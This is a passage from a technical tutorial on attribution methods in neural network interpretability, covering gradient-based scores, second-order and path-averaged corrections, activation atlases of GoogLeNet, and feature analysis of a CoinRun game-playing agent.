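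Later layers can also make up for the part that was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they removed an attention layer in this way, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

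This version of Chinchilla learned such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause, therefore can't be the only one.

Suppose a layer adds 10 to a logit, and later layers restore 7 when that layer is removed. Ablation then shows an effect of 3. If the later layers respond in proportion to how much of the layer's output is removed, the gradient already includes their response and the score is also 3. The two methods agree, but neither shows that the layer supplied 10. If the later layers respond only once most of the layer's output is gone, the score is 10, which looks too high next to the ablation effect but correctly describes what the layer supplied. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation grew roughly in proportion to a layer's direct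 contribution, but they compared different prompts, so their result doesn't show which kind of response occurs as a single layer is gradually removed.

We can lower the layer's output in steps and record the logit at each one. We can also measure the layer's direct effect, which is 10, by removing it while holding all later layers at their original outputs. Neither number alone is the layer's true importance, because 3 is the effect on the output of removing the layer, while 10 is what the layer contributed when the network was intact.

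## Correcting the estimate

If a check shows that the scores are too inaccurate, one can improve them without ablating every unit. The options, in rough order of the computation they need, are to change the rules of the backward pass, add a second-order term to the estimate, average the gradient along a path, or measure some units exactly and use their errors to adjust the rest.

It helps to decide first whether the scores should predict the effect of removing one unit or divide the output into shares, because some corrections make the scores better for one purpose and worse for the other.

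### Changing the backward pass

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed for attributing a network's output to its inputs, needs only one backward pass. It also runs the network on a reference input. At each nonlinear function, it replaces the gradient with the change in the function's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input.

In the earlier example of the saturated ear detector, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the activation is 2 and the reference value is 0. As h goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the changes is 0.5. The unit's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true effect, whereas activation times gradient gives 0.

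Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, applied DeepLIFT to the hidden units of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They simultaneously reset the tenth of a layer's units that differed most from their reference values, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores. DeepLIFT's error was 8% lower than the linear estimate's in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second, and it took almost the same time to run. However, the ratio rule alone hardly reduced the error, and nearly all the improvement came from a more complicated second rule for the fully connected layers.

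Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. They compare ReLU(h₁ − 1 − h₂) with ReLU(ReLU(h₁ − 1) − h₂), which are equal whenever the activations are non-negative. At activations of 3 and 1, the ratio rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version and 2 and −1 for the second. The objection is serious if the scores are meant to describe what the network computes, but less serious if they are only a quick way to choose units for ablation.

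Two newer methods change the backward pass for language models. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that this signal preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next and that computing it takes a single backward pass. GIM changes how the gradient passes through softmax and the steps that rescale activations.

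GIM corrects for a kind of compensation inside attention heads. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two words that carry the same information. Lowering one word's attention score shifts weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation, so both words can receive credit.

This may help when the aim is to find every part of a circuit, but it can make the scores of single components less accurate. Zhang and Wang compared GIM with ordinary attribution patching on 13 combinations of model and task, measuring the error on the five components with the largest true effects. GIM's error was significantly higher on 12 of the 13. On a task where GPT-2 chooses between names, the error was 18.1% with attribution patching and 54.7% with GIM. This is likely because changing only one of the two words'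 scores has no effect, so an attribution score that gives it credit overstates the effect of that change.

The choice of measure matters here too. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. A changed backward rule is therefore worth trying, since it takes little compute, but only if the scores are checked against the kind of intervention they are supposed to predict.

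### Adding a second-order term

Instead of treating the gradient as constant, we can assume that it changes at a constant rate. If the activation changes by d, the target then changes by roughly

g × d + ½ × c × d²,

where g is the gradient and c is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang write the error of the linear estimate as the second term plus a remainder. For a component made up of many numbers, c becomes a matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, with one entry for each pair of numbers.

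For y = h² at h = 3, the gradient is 6 and the curvature is 2. Removing the unit gives d = −3, so the first term predicts a fall of 18. The second term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which reduces the predicted fall to 9. This is exact because the expansion of h² has no further terms.

A program can find the second term without building the matrix, which would have about 10.7 billion entries for mixed4d. It computes the gradient, multiplies it by the planned change in each activation, adds up the products, and differentiates the total again. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

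The correction can overshoot if the activation changes a lot. Take log(1 + eʰ), a smooth version of a ReLU, and raise h from 0 to 10. The true rise is 9.3. The gradient at the start is 0.5, so the linear estimate is 5. The curvature there is 0.25, so the second term adds 12.5 and gives 17.5, further from the true rise than the linear estimate. The correction overshoots because the curvature is high at h = 0 but soon falls to nearly zero as h rises.

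To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several equal steps and recalculate both terms at each one. In this example, five steps give an estimate of 9.5. The table shows some of their results for language models, again as the average error on the five components with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
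| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, choosing between names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, as in the example. For recalling facts, the correction hardly helped even with five steps, so most of the error there must come from something these few local curvature measurements don't capture.

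### Why the unit's own curvature is a poor guide

It would be easier to look only at the curvature of the unit's own activation function, which requires no second backward pass. Suppose a neuron turns its input z into an activation a = f(z), and the rest of the network turns a into y = F(a). The chain rule gives the curvature of y with respect to z as

F″(a) × f′(z)² + F′(a) × f″(z).

The unit's own curvature, f″(z), appears only in the second part. If f is a straight line, f″ is zero, but the later layers can still make y curve. A sharply curved f adds little curvature to y if those layers hardly respond to the neuron.

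When Zhang and Wang used f″(z) to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. Their correction omits the factor F′(a), which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the target. So the result doesn't rule out a more careful local correction, but such a correction would still lack the first part of the formula.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their *reliability score* is the size of that term divided by the size of the linear estimate. For y = h² at 3, it is 9/18 = 0.5, which suggests that the estimate could be wrong by half its own size. They build a three-step routine on it:

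1. Screen all components with the linear estimate.
2. Flag those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with the second-order correction.

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of those with estimates wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The threshold performed much better when the components whose activations changed least were excluded. In the GPT-2 example, the head that detects repeated words had a reliability score of 1.32. The correction raised its estimated effect from 0.17 to 0.40 and its rank from 27th to 12th, but its true effect was 0.77.

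The routine saves less than it seems to, because calculating a component's reliability score already produces the number needed for a one-step correction. Flagging makes more sense for corrections that take more compute, such as a five-step correction or a real intervention.

Correcting units one by one has a similar problem. It takes about two backward passes per unit, while changing the unit and rerunning the network takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The second-order correction can save compute only if one calculation covers many units. Zhang and Wang describe a way to get the corrections for all components from a single calculation that changes them all together.

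The shortcut gives each unit half of its interaction with every other unit. In the earlier example of y = h₁ × h₂ at activations of 2 and 3, the linear scores of 6 and 6 correctly predict the effect of ablating each unit. Neither unit has any curvature of its own, so an individual correction would not change the scores. The shortcut subtracts 3 from each. The resulting scores of 3 and 3 add up to the output, but they no longer predict the effect of removing one unit. The shortcut is a good choice when interactions are weak, or when we want each unit's share of the output.

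The second-order term does not help for many image classifiers. Between mixed4d and the logits, GoogLeNet contains only weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, so the response is piecewise linear and its curvature is zero almost everywhere. The saturated ear detector has zero gradient and zero curvature, so its corrected score is still zero. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes a smooth response, which language models have because they use attention and smooth activation functions.

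### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Integrated gradients* can deal with these bends because it looks at the whole distance between the reference value and the actual activation. Sundararajan and colleagues defined it for a network's inputs, but it works the same way for a hidden layer. Write h for the layer's list of activations, r for the list of reference values and F for the part of the network above the layer. The share of unit i is

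(hᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(r + t(h − r)) dt.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for unit i. As t goes from 0 to 1, the activations of all units move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values, and the integral is the average of gᵢ along that line.

The shares add up to the change in the output. To prove this, let φ(t) be the output at point t on the line. By the chain rule, φ′(t) is the sum over all units of (hᵢ − rᵢ) × gᵢ at that point. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the shares, and integrating φ′(t) gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(h) − F(r). A ReLU has no gradient at its bend, but this doesn't matter if the line crosses the bend at isolated points.

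As h goes from 0 to 2 in y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the gradient is 1 for the first half of the distance and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in y.

A program approximates the integral by averaging over several points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the shares with the actual change in the output and adding points if the two disagree. Too few points can cause a noticeable error even in the simple example. With ten evenly spaced points ending at h = 2, only the four below h = 1 have a gradient of 1, so the score is 0.8. Using the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives the correct score of 1.

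Moving all the units together takes the same number of passes however many units the layer has. This is a reasonable amount of computation for a flow diagram or any other display whose widths should add up to a total. However, the shares measure something different from ablation, and for the product above the method gives 3 and 3, as the second-order shortcut does.

One can instead move a single unit along its own path while holding the others fixed. This gives the exact effect of changing that unit, apart from the error from using a limited number of points. But the calculation must be repeated for each unit. Zhang and Wang estimate that with ten points, scoring the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. With equal numbers of backward passes, their five-step correction did about as well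 as this version on seven of nine tasks and better on two. Direct patching needs only one forward pass per head, so neither method is a sensible way to measure heads individually.

Different remedies can also identify different components as important. Li and Subramani scored the components of five language models on six tasks, using both RelP and a version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path. The two sets of scores for the same example had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than the circuits path averaging found for two different tasks. These differences are a strong reason to test either method's output before treating it as the model's circuit, though they don't show which method is more accurate.

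### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a variant called *conductance*, which follows a straight path in the input instead of the hidden layer. For a photograph, the path usually starts with a black image and gradually brightens it. The hidden activations change along the way, usually not in a straight line. A unit's conductance is the total of its gradient times the change in its activation over all the small steps:

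∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) × hᵢ′(t) dt.

The original definition also summed over every pixel, and the calculation was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved that the simpler formula above is equivalent. Melander and colleagues used this simpler formula in CODEC.

The two paths can give different shares. Suppose y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both activations are 1 in the photograph. A straight path in the hidden layer gives each unit 0.5. But if h₁ reaches 1 before h₂ becomes active as the image brightens, conductance gives h₁ 1 and h₂ 0, because the output is already at its maximum when h₂ starts to rise.

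Conductance has the advantage that every set of activations on its path comes from running the network on an image, though the image may be unusually dark. A straight path in the hidden layer can pass through combinations of activations that no image produces. However, a unit can become active partway along conductance's input path and inactive again before the end. If the gradient is 1 while the unit's activation rises and 0 while it falls, the unit receives credit even though it is inactive in the photograph being explained.

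Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten channels with the highest conductance, one at a time. The fall in the logit correlated at 0.79 with conductance and at 0.92 with activation times gradient. They call the second figure partly an artefact, because removing one channel at a time resembles measuring a gradient. That objection makes sense if the goal is to find each channel's share of the output, but activation times gradient was better at predicting the effect of single ablations.

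Conductance was better than activation times gradient at finding channels typical of a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the channels with the highest total scores for each class and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. With five channels, accuracy averaged 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the averages were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

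In the digit-recognition test, where many units changed at once, path averaging had almost exactly the same error as the linear estimate. With ten steps, it took 564 seconds, while the linear estimate took 14. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because the linear estimate is vulnerable to saturation. Even so, these results are a good reason to measure how much path averaging improves the estimate on one's own network before adopting it.

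### The argument from axioms

Much of the support for integrated gradients comes from proofs rather than experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues start with properties that a method of dividing credit should have:

- The shares add up to the change in the output.
- A unit that never affects the output gets nothing.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- If an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

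"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users to argue that only path-based methods have all of these properties. Adding a symmetry requirement leaves only the straight-line path.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem covers a different class of functions from those that neural networks compute, so it doesn't apply to them directly. They repaired the argument by adding an axiom that no unit should get a negative share if the output never falls as the units move from their reference values to their actual ones. Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of axioms that each lead to the same method. The uniqueness claim can therefore be made rigorous, but anyone who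 rejects an axiom can reject the conclusion of a proof that relies on it.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short online post, adds an argument for using the straight path in hidden layers. We can describe a layer's activations with many sets of perpendicular directions. If we choose a set in which one direction points exactly along the current activations, all the others are inactive, so that direction should get all the credit. Only the straight path guarantees this. The argument is convincing where no set of directions has a special status, as in the residual stream of a language model. It is weaker for the channels of GoogLeNet, because a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives them that status.

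One commenter on the post questioned whether shares need to add up to the output, and doubted that any sensible method could make them do so. The disagreement seems to be about what the shares are for. They need to add up if a display uses them to divide a logit into parts, but not if they are only used to choose which units to ablate.

None of these proofs determines the reference value, which can change the answer completely. With h = 2 and a reference of 0, the saturated ear detector gets a share of 1. If we instead use its average activation as the reference, and that average is 1, its share is 0 because y is already 1 at that activation. Apollo Research acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose. Using averages causes another problem when we trace credit through several layers. If x is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, its average is 1. The next unit, ReLU(x − 1),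 then has an average of 0.5, but running it on the average x gives 0. The shares for the two layers are therefore calculated from inconsistent references.

### Using a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues correct the linear estimate with a method called Guided-AP, which patches a few components and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest. It doesn't require calculating any curvature. The method works if many of the errors have the same sign and a similar size.

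For a single prompt, they allow 256 exact measurements per layer of neurons. They use 64 of these on a sample of neurons from across the range of scores, calculate the error of each estimate in the sample, and add the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They use the other 192 on the neurons with the highest scores outside the sample. For every measured neuron, they replace the estimate with the exact effect.

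The median is useful because a few errors are very large. If the sampled errors are −0.3, −0.25, −0.2, −0.2 and 4, the median is −0.2 and the mean is 0.61. Adding the mean would make most estimates worse. The median also did better than the mean in all nine tested combinations of model and task.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with measuring only the highest-scoring neurons for the same amount of time. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower for choosing between names, 20% lower for making verbs agree with their subjects and 26% lower for recalling facts. The reductions were 14–18% on Qwen3-32B, where Guided-AP measured only 1% of the neurons in each layer.

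Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change the order of those neurons, so this correction can't be used to find an important neuron that the linear estimate ranked too low. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for estimating effect sizes or totals accurately than for listing candidates.

With many prompts for the same task, researchers can correct the estimate for each component separately. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added these averages to the heads' average scores on 100 new prompts. For fact recall, this reduced the error in the average scores by 75–79% in two Qwen models, even though the original measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads. The correction required no exact measurements on the new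 prompts.

The same procedure increased the error by 52% when one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, chose between names. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Guided-AP had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. It is therefore worth testing the correction on held-out prompts before applying it to the rest. Where it did help, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it must be applied to roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

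### Measured costs

The number of passes can be a misleading guide to running time, because a computer can run many exact measurements in parallel. On one of the Qwen models, one second-order calculation took about as long as 15 exact measurements. Zhang and colleagues also timed several remedies on Gemma-2-9B while it recalled facts. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of the absolute true effects.

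| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Guided-AP, 256 measurements | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Path averaging for 256 neurons, one at a time, four points | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| Four-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 131.6 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 53.4 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took more than twice as long as patching every neuron in the layer. The accuracy comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second-order and path methods corrected only 256 neurons, while Guided-AP adjusted all of them. But the timings make it hard to justify using either the second-order or the path method to correct neurons one at a time. The linear estimate in the first row was wrong by less than 2% overall, so many users would have no reason to correct it.

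Most of these results come from language models and from patching between two inputs, so they may not apply to an image classifier with a reference value of zero. Zhang and Wang tested zero as the reference in some language models. For GPT-2's choice between names, the second-order correction reduced the median error from 13.2% to 2.2%. The correction doesn't help with GoogLeNet, where the second-order term is zero. Guided-AP could work there if the common adjustment leaves out units that are already at zero.

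For a display that lists the 20 most important channels for one photograph, the simplest correction is to ablate each one and show the measured effect, which takes 20 forward passes. Path averaging is better if the display has to divide the logit among all the channels.

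## Two displays put to use: a map of an image classifier and a game-playing agent

In two projects, researchers built a display from attribution scores, noticed something strange in it, and tested whether it was real. One project mapped GoogLeNet using activation times gradient. The other used integrated gradients to explain an *agent*, a network that chooses actions, as it played a video game.

### A map of a million activations

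*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps what a layer detects across a million photographs:

1. Run the network on a million ImageNet training images. From each, keep the activations of all channels at one random position away from the edges. For mixed4c, a layer in the middle of GoogLeNet, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Use UMAP, a dimensionality-reduction method, to turn each list into a point on a plane, with similar lists close together.
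3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an icon for each average.
5. Score every list on all 1,000 logits, average the scores in each cell, and label the cell with the class that has the highest average.

Step 4 needs a small change to the usual way of making icons, because the image has to excite many channels in the right proportions. The usual method maximises the dot product between the image's activations and the average. Suppose the average is (1, 1). An image that produces (5, 0) then scores 5, while one that produces (2, 2) scores only 4 despite having the right proportions. The atlas team multiplied the dot product by the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and lower otherwise. With this change, (5, 0) scores about 3.5 and (2, 2) still scores 4, so the image with the right proportions scores higher.

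The map of mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, then legs and the ground under them. The ground blends through sand into water. The labels suggest the network uses surroundings as evidence. Cells with only water in them support "starfish" and other sea animals, and cells with people in them support things people use or wear, such as "flute" and "bow tie".

A label shows only the class with the highest score, which can hide other evidence. In mixed4d, icons of windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat", but the windows support "streetcar" even more. A user interested in fireboats therefore has to select that class to see how strongly each cell supports it. The same problem arises when making a map for a single class. Fish often appear with snorkellers, but a map of "snorkel" leaves them out if it keeps only the activations that support "snorkel" more than any other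 class. The map includes them if it keeps all activations with a large score on "snorkel".

Positions on the map are less informative than the icons and labels. UMAP's settings can change the layout considerably, a coarse grid can hide a feature by averaging, and similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. The team also found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

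### Why the labels are better in later layers

Suppose a cell in an early layer contains patches of striped texture from four photographs, and their scores on "tabby cat" are 0.9, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The average is 0, even though the texture affected the logit in every photograph. If the scores on "doormat" are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.05. "Doormat" may then become the label, because one of the 1,000 classes will always average slightly higher than the rest.

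This is roughly what happened in GoogLeNet. The average scores in early layers were very small, and the team calls the top classes there "fairly arbitrary", because a texture is weak evidence of the class without its context. The individual scores could still be accurate, because the context is lost only when they are averaged.

Each logit is a linear function of the activations at mixed5b, plus a constant bias for its class. The activations at a given position therefore add the same amount to a logit whatever the rest of the image contains. This also means that averaging the scores in a cell gives the same result as scoring the cell's average activations. A label at mixed5b correctly identifies the logit that the activations raise most, although the icon above it may still be misleading.

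The layers in between show how the classifier adds context. Sand and water occupy separate cells in mixed4c, both strongly supporting "sandbar", while a single icon shows them together in mixed5b.

### From a grey whale to a great white shark

To see how the network tells two similar classes apart, the team plotted activations by the difference between their scores on the two logits. Activations that favour one class appear on the left and those that favour the other on the right, with similar ones grouped vertically.

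In the plot of "snorkel" against "scuba diver", one icon on the scuba side was round, shiny and metallic, and its activations strongly supported "steam locomotive". The team concluded that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the plot of "grey whale" against "great white shark", one icon on the shark side looked like a baseball. In the mixed5b map for the shark, the same kind of activation supported many kinds of balls, with "baseball" first. The team's explanation is that the red stitching on a baseball resembles the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

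If this is right, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should favour the shark class. When the team pasted in a small baseball, the top class changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

Adding a baseball can change the classifier's output from whale to shark if the shark's logit is already high. Suppose the logits are 12 for the whale, 10 for the shark and 2 for the baseball, and each unit of baseball adds 3 to the shark's logit and 6 to the baseball's. One unit gives 12, 13 and 8, so the output is shark. Three units give 12, 19 and 20, so the output is baseball.

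A third comparison, "frying pan" against "wok", showed noodles on the wok side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered its score less than the other patches had lowered theirs. This weaker effect is expected, because the noodle icons were closer to the middle of the plot, where the two classes' scores differ less. But one case is little evidence that the size of the difference is reliable in general.

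The team then tried ten patches on 1,000 training images per class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the team could choose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for the patch. Several attempts per image would raise almost any patch's success rate, so the lower figure is the better summary. The team also tested patches of random noise for comparison, because a patch might succeed merely by covering up the whale.

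These results are good evidence that people can use the map to find a real weakness in the classifier, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a baseball excites many units. To show that the suspected detector is responsible, one would have to remove it and check that the baseball no longer has its effect.

The success rates also apply only to patches the team had chosen. In the atlas article, the team acknowledges that some comparisons reveal no such patches, some icons have little or no effect, and it tested only one network. So we can't conclude that a strange icon has a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to a real weakness. To estimate that chance, someone would have to pick class pairs at random, record a prediction for each and count the failures too.

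### Patches found without a map

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that automates the search. It first synthesises patches that change one class into another. It then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations just before the logits, excluding any that the network would classify as likely examples of the target class. It tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the best ten. The program found working patches for all nine earlier examples that Casper and colleagues knew of for ImageNet classifiers, including three from the atlas project.

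The same program shows how far the baseball result is likely to extend. For each of the 1,000 classes, Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake its images for each of the five classes it most often confused with that class. The best natural patch worked on at least half of the images in about 19% of these 5,000 pairs. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, such as street signs and fire engines, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images. A baseball can probably make the network mistake a whale for a shark because the two logits are already close, and it would be much less likely to make the network mistake a teapot for a shark.

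Finding a particular flaw is also harder than finding any flaw. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a test with 12 *trojans*, which are triggers that researchers plant in a network to make it give a chosen answer. Groups of 100 people each looked at synthetic images from one of nine methods and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. Icons of inner neurons strongly associated with the chosen class helped less than icons of the class output itself, probably because many of the inner neurons had nothing to do with the trigger. The participants didn't have an atlas or a plot comparing two classes, so the study didn't directly test the method that found the baseball, but it is still a reason to doubt that looking through icons will reliably uncover a flaw that matters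 to an auditor.

### An agent that plays CoinRun

In 2020, a team that included Olah built a display for a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, so a player can't succeed by memorising a route.

At every step, the network receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with no memory of earlier images. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a *value*, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, reduced slightly the longer that will take. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed roughly 1 in 200 levels.

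The value is a convenient target because it is a single number with a clear meaning, the agent's estimated prospects. An object that raises this estimate, such as a coin, gets a positive score, and one that lowers it, such as a buzzsaw, gets a negative score.

The team avoided some of the problems with noisy gradients by designing the network differently. Instead of max pooling, it used a smoother kind of pooling with non-overlapping windows, in which every position in a window affects the result. It also used five convolutional layers rather than twelve, which made the biggest difference because it concentrated the object detectors in the third layer. Because of these choices, the display's success may not carry over to networks built without interpretability in mind.

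The team computed the scores with integrated gradients rather than activation times gradient because the gradient may change as the activations rise from zero. Zero was a sensible reference value because the network's output with the whole layer set to zero was similar in size to the average value. The program averages the gradient at ten points, the last at the actual activations. The same rule gave 0.8 instead of 1 for the saturated ear detector, so the totals are only approximate.

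### Factoring scores instead of activations

The team used NMF to reduce the third layer's 32 channels to a few directions. It first tried factoring the activations from a few thousand game images, then tried factoring the scores, keeping positive and negative scores separate.

Factoring the scores worked better when the number of directions was small. NMF uses the available directions mainly to represent the largest numbers in its matrix. Suppose a wall detector has an activation of 10 and contributes 0.001 to the value, while a coin detector has an activation of 2 and contributes 0.03. With only one direction, NMF would represent the wall detector if it factored the activations, but the coin detector if it factored the scores.

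The results on the real network were similar. When the team factored the activations into 16 directions, the first four responded to short walls; the agent's speed (which the game shows in a corner of the image) or the left edge of the screen; long walls; and the left ends of platforms. When the team factored the scores into four directions, they responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The comparison isn't quite even, because later directions among the 16 also responded to coins and buzzsaws. But it shows why a display with room for only a few features should take their effects into account.

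With both methods, most directions consisted almost entirely of a single channel. NMF therefore mainly selected channels, whereas in GoogLeNet it was used to combine them.

The usual methods for making synthetic icons produced clouds of colour for all but the first layer, and none of the variations the team tried helped. The team suspects that the game requires so little visual skill that the network relies on small patterns of pixels, which behave unpredictably in artificial images. Instead of synthetic icons, the team used patches from real game images that strongly activated each direction.

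These patches could still mislead, because the coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which indicates that the agent is moving right at full speed. A display that used one icon for every position would show this square as a coin. The team therefore made a second version of the icon that shows what activates the feature at each position.

The finished display gives each feature a colour and overlays its positive and negative scores on the game image, one step at a time. The scores were concentrated in very few places. In one image, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute score. The team blurred the scores so that stronger effects would cover a larger area, which made their exact locations less clear.

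### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

To find errors, the team looked for steps at which an action turned out much better or worse than the value had predicted. It then used the display to find out why, and discovered two "hallucinations", in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there.

In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The display showed a positive score for the coin feature on a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The buzzsaw feature responded to the grey-blue agent, which was crouching against a mottled background. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative score was on the agent.

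Neither error lasted long enough to affect how the agent played. Both explanations are plausible because each accounts for a sudden change in the value and refers to something visible in the image. One could test them directly by erasing the yellow-brown shape or changing the agent's colour, then recomputing the value.

The display also helped explain why the agent failed some levels. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. Without any memory of the buzzsaw, the agent moved too far right and couldn't avoid it when it reappeared.

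### Removing the buzzsaw feature

The team tested its account of the features by editing the network. If a feature has direction v and the activations at one position are h, the edit replaces h with

h − (h · v / v · v) v

before the next layer uses it. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. In practice, the team built the calculation into the next layer's weights. Because each direction was nearly a single channel, the edit was almost the same as disconnecting that channel.

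The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, according to what it collided with. The team ran every version on 10,000 levels.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
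| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly affected any other kind of failure. This is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws and does little else that matters in the game. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had a slightly less selective effect. It also made collisions with right-moving enemies more common, possibly because enemies can turn around.

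For the last row, the team made the buzzsaws invisible, and the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the resulting increase in hits, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The team tried repeating the edit to remove the remaining detection, but couldn't get beyond about 50% of the increase without harming the agent's other abilities.

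The display showed a clear buzzsaw feature with negative scores in the right places, but it did not show that the feature was responsible for less than half of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. This is a practical case of the redundancy problem described earlier. The comparison with invisible buzzsaws is a good way to detect the problem because it measures the total effect of removing all the information about an object. Researchers can then compare this total with the effect of removing any one feature.

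The edits were also only an indirect test of the scores, because the scores explain the agent's value output, while the number of collisions depends on its actions. Both outputs are computed from the third layer, so an edit there affects both. The results therefore confirm what the feature detects and that it affects the agent's play, but not that a score of, say, −0.05 on a particular buzzsaw was the right size.

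### Unexpected signs and large remainders

Most scores had the expected sign, but some did not. In one image, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it.

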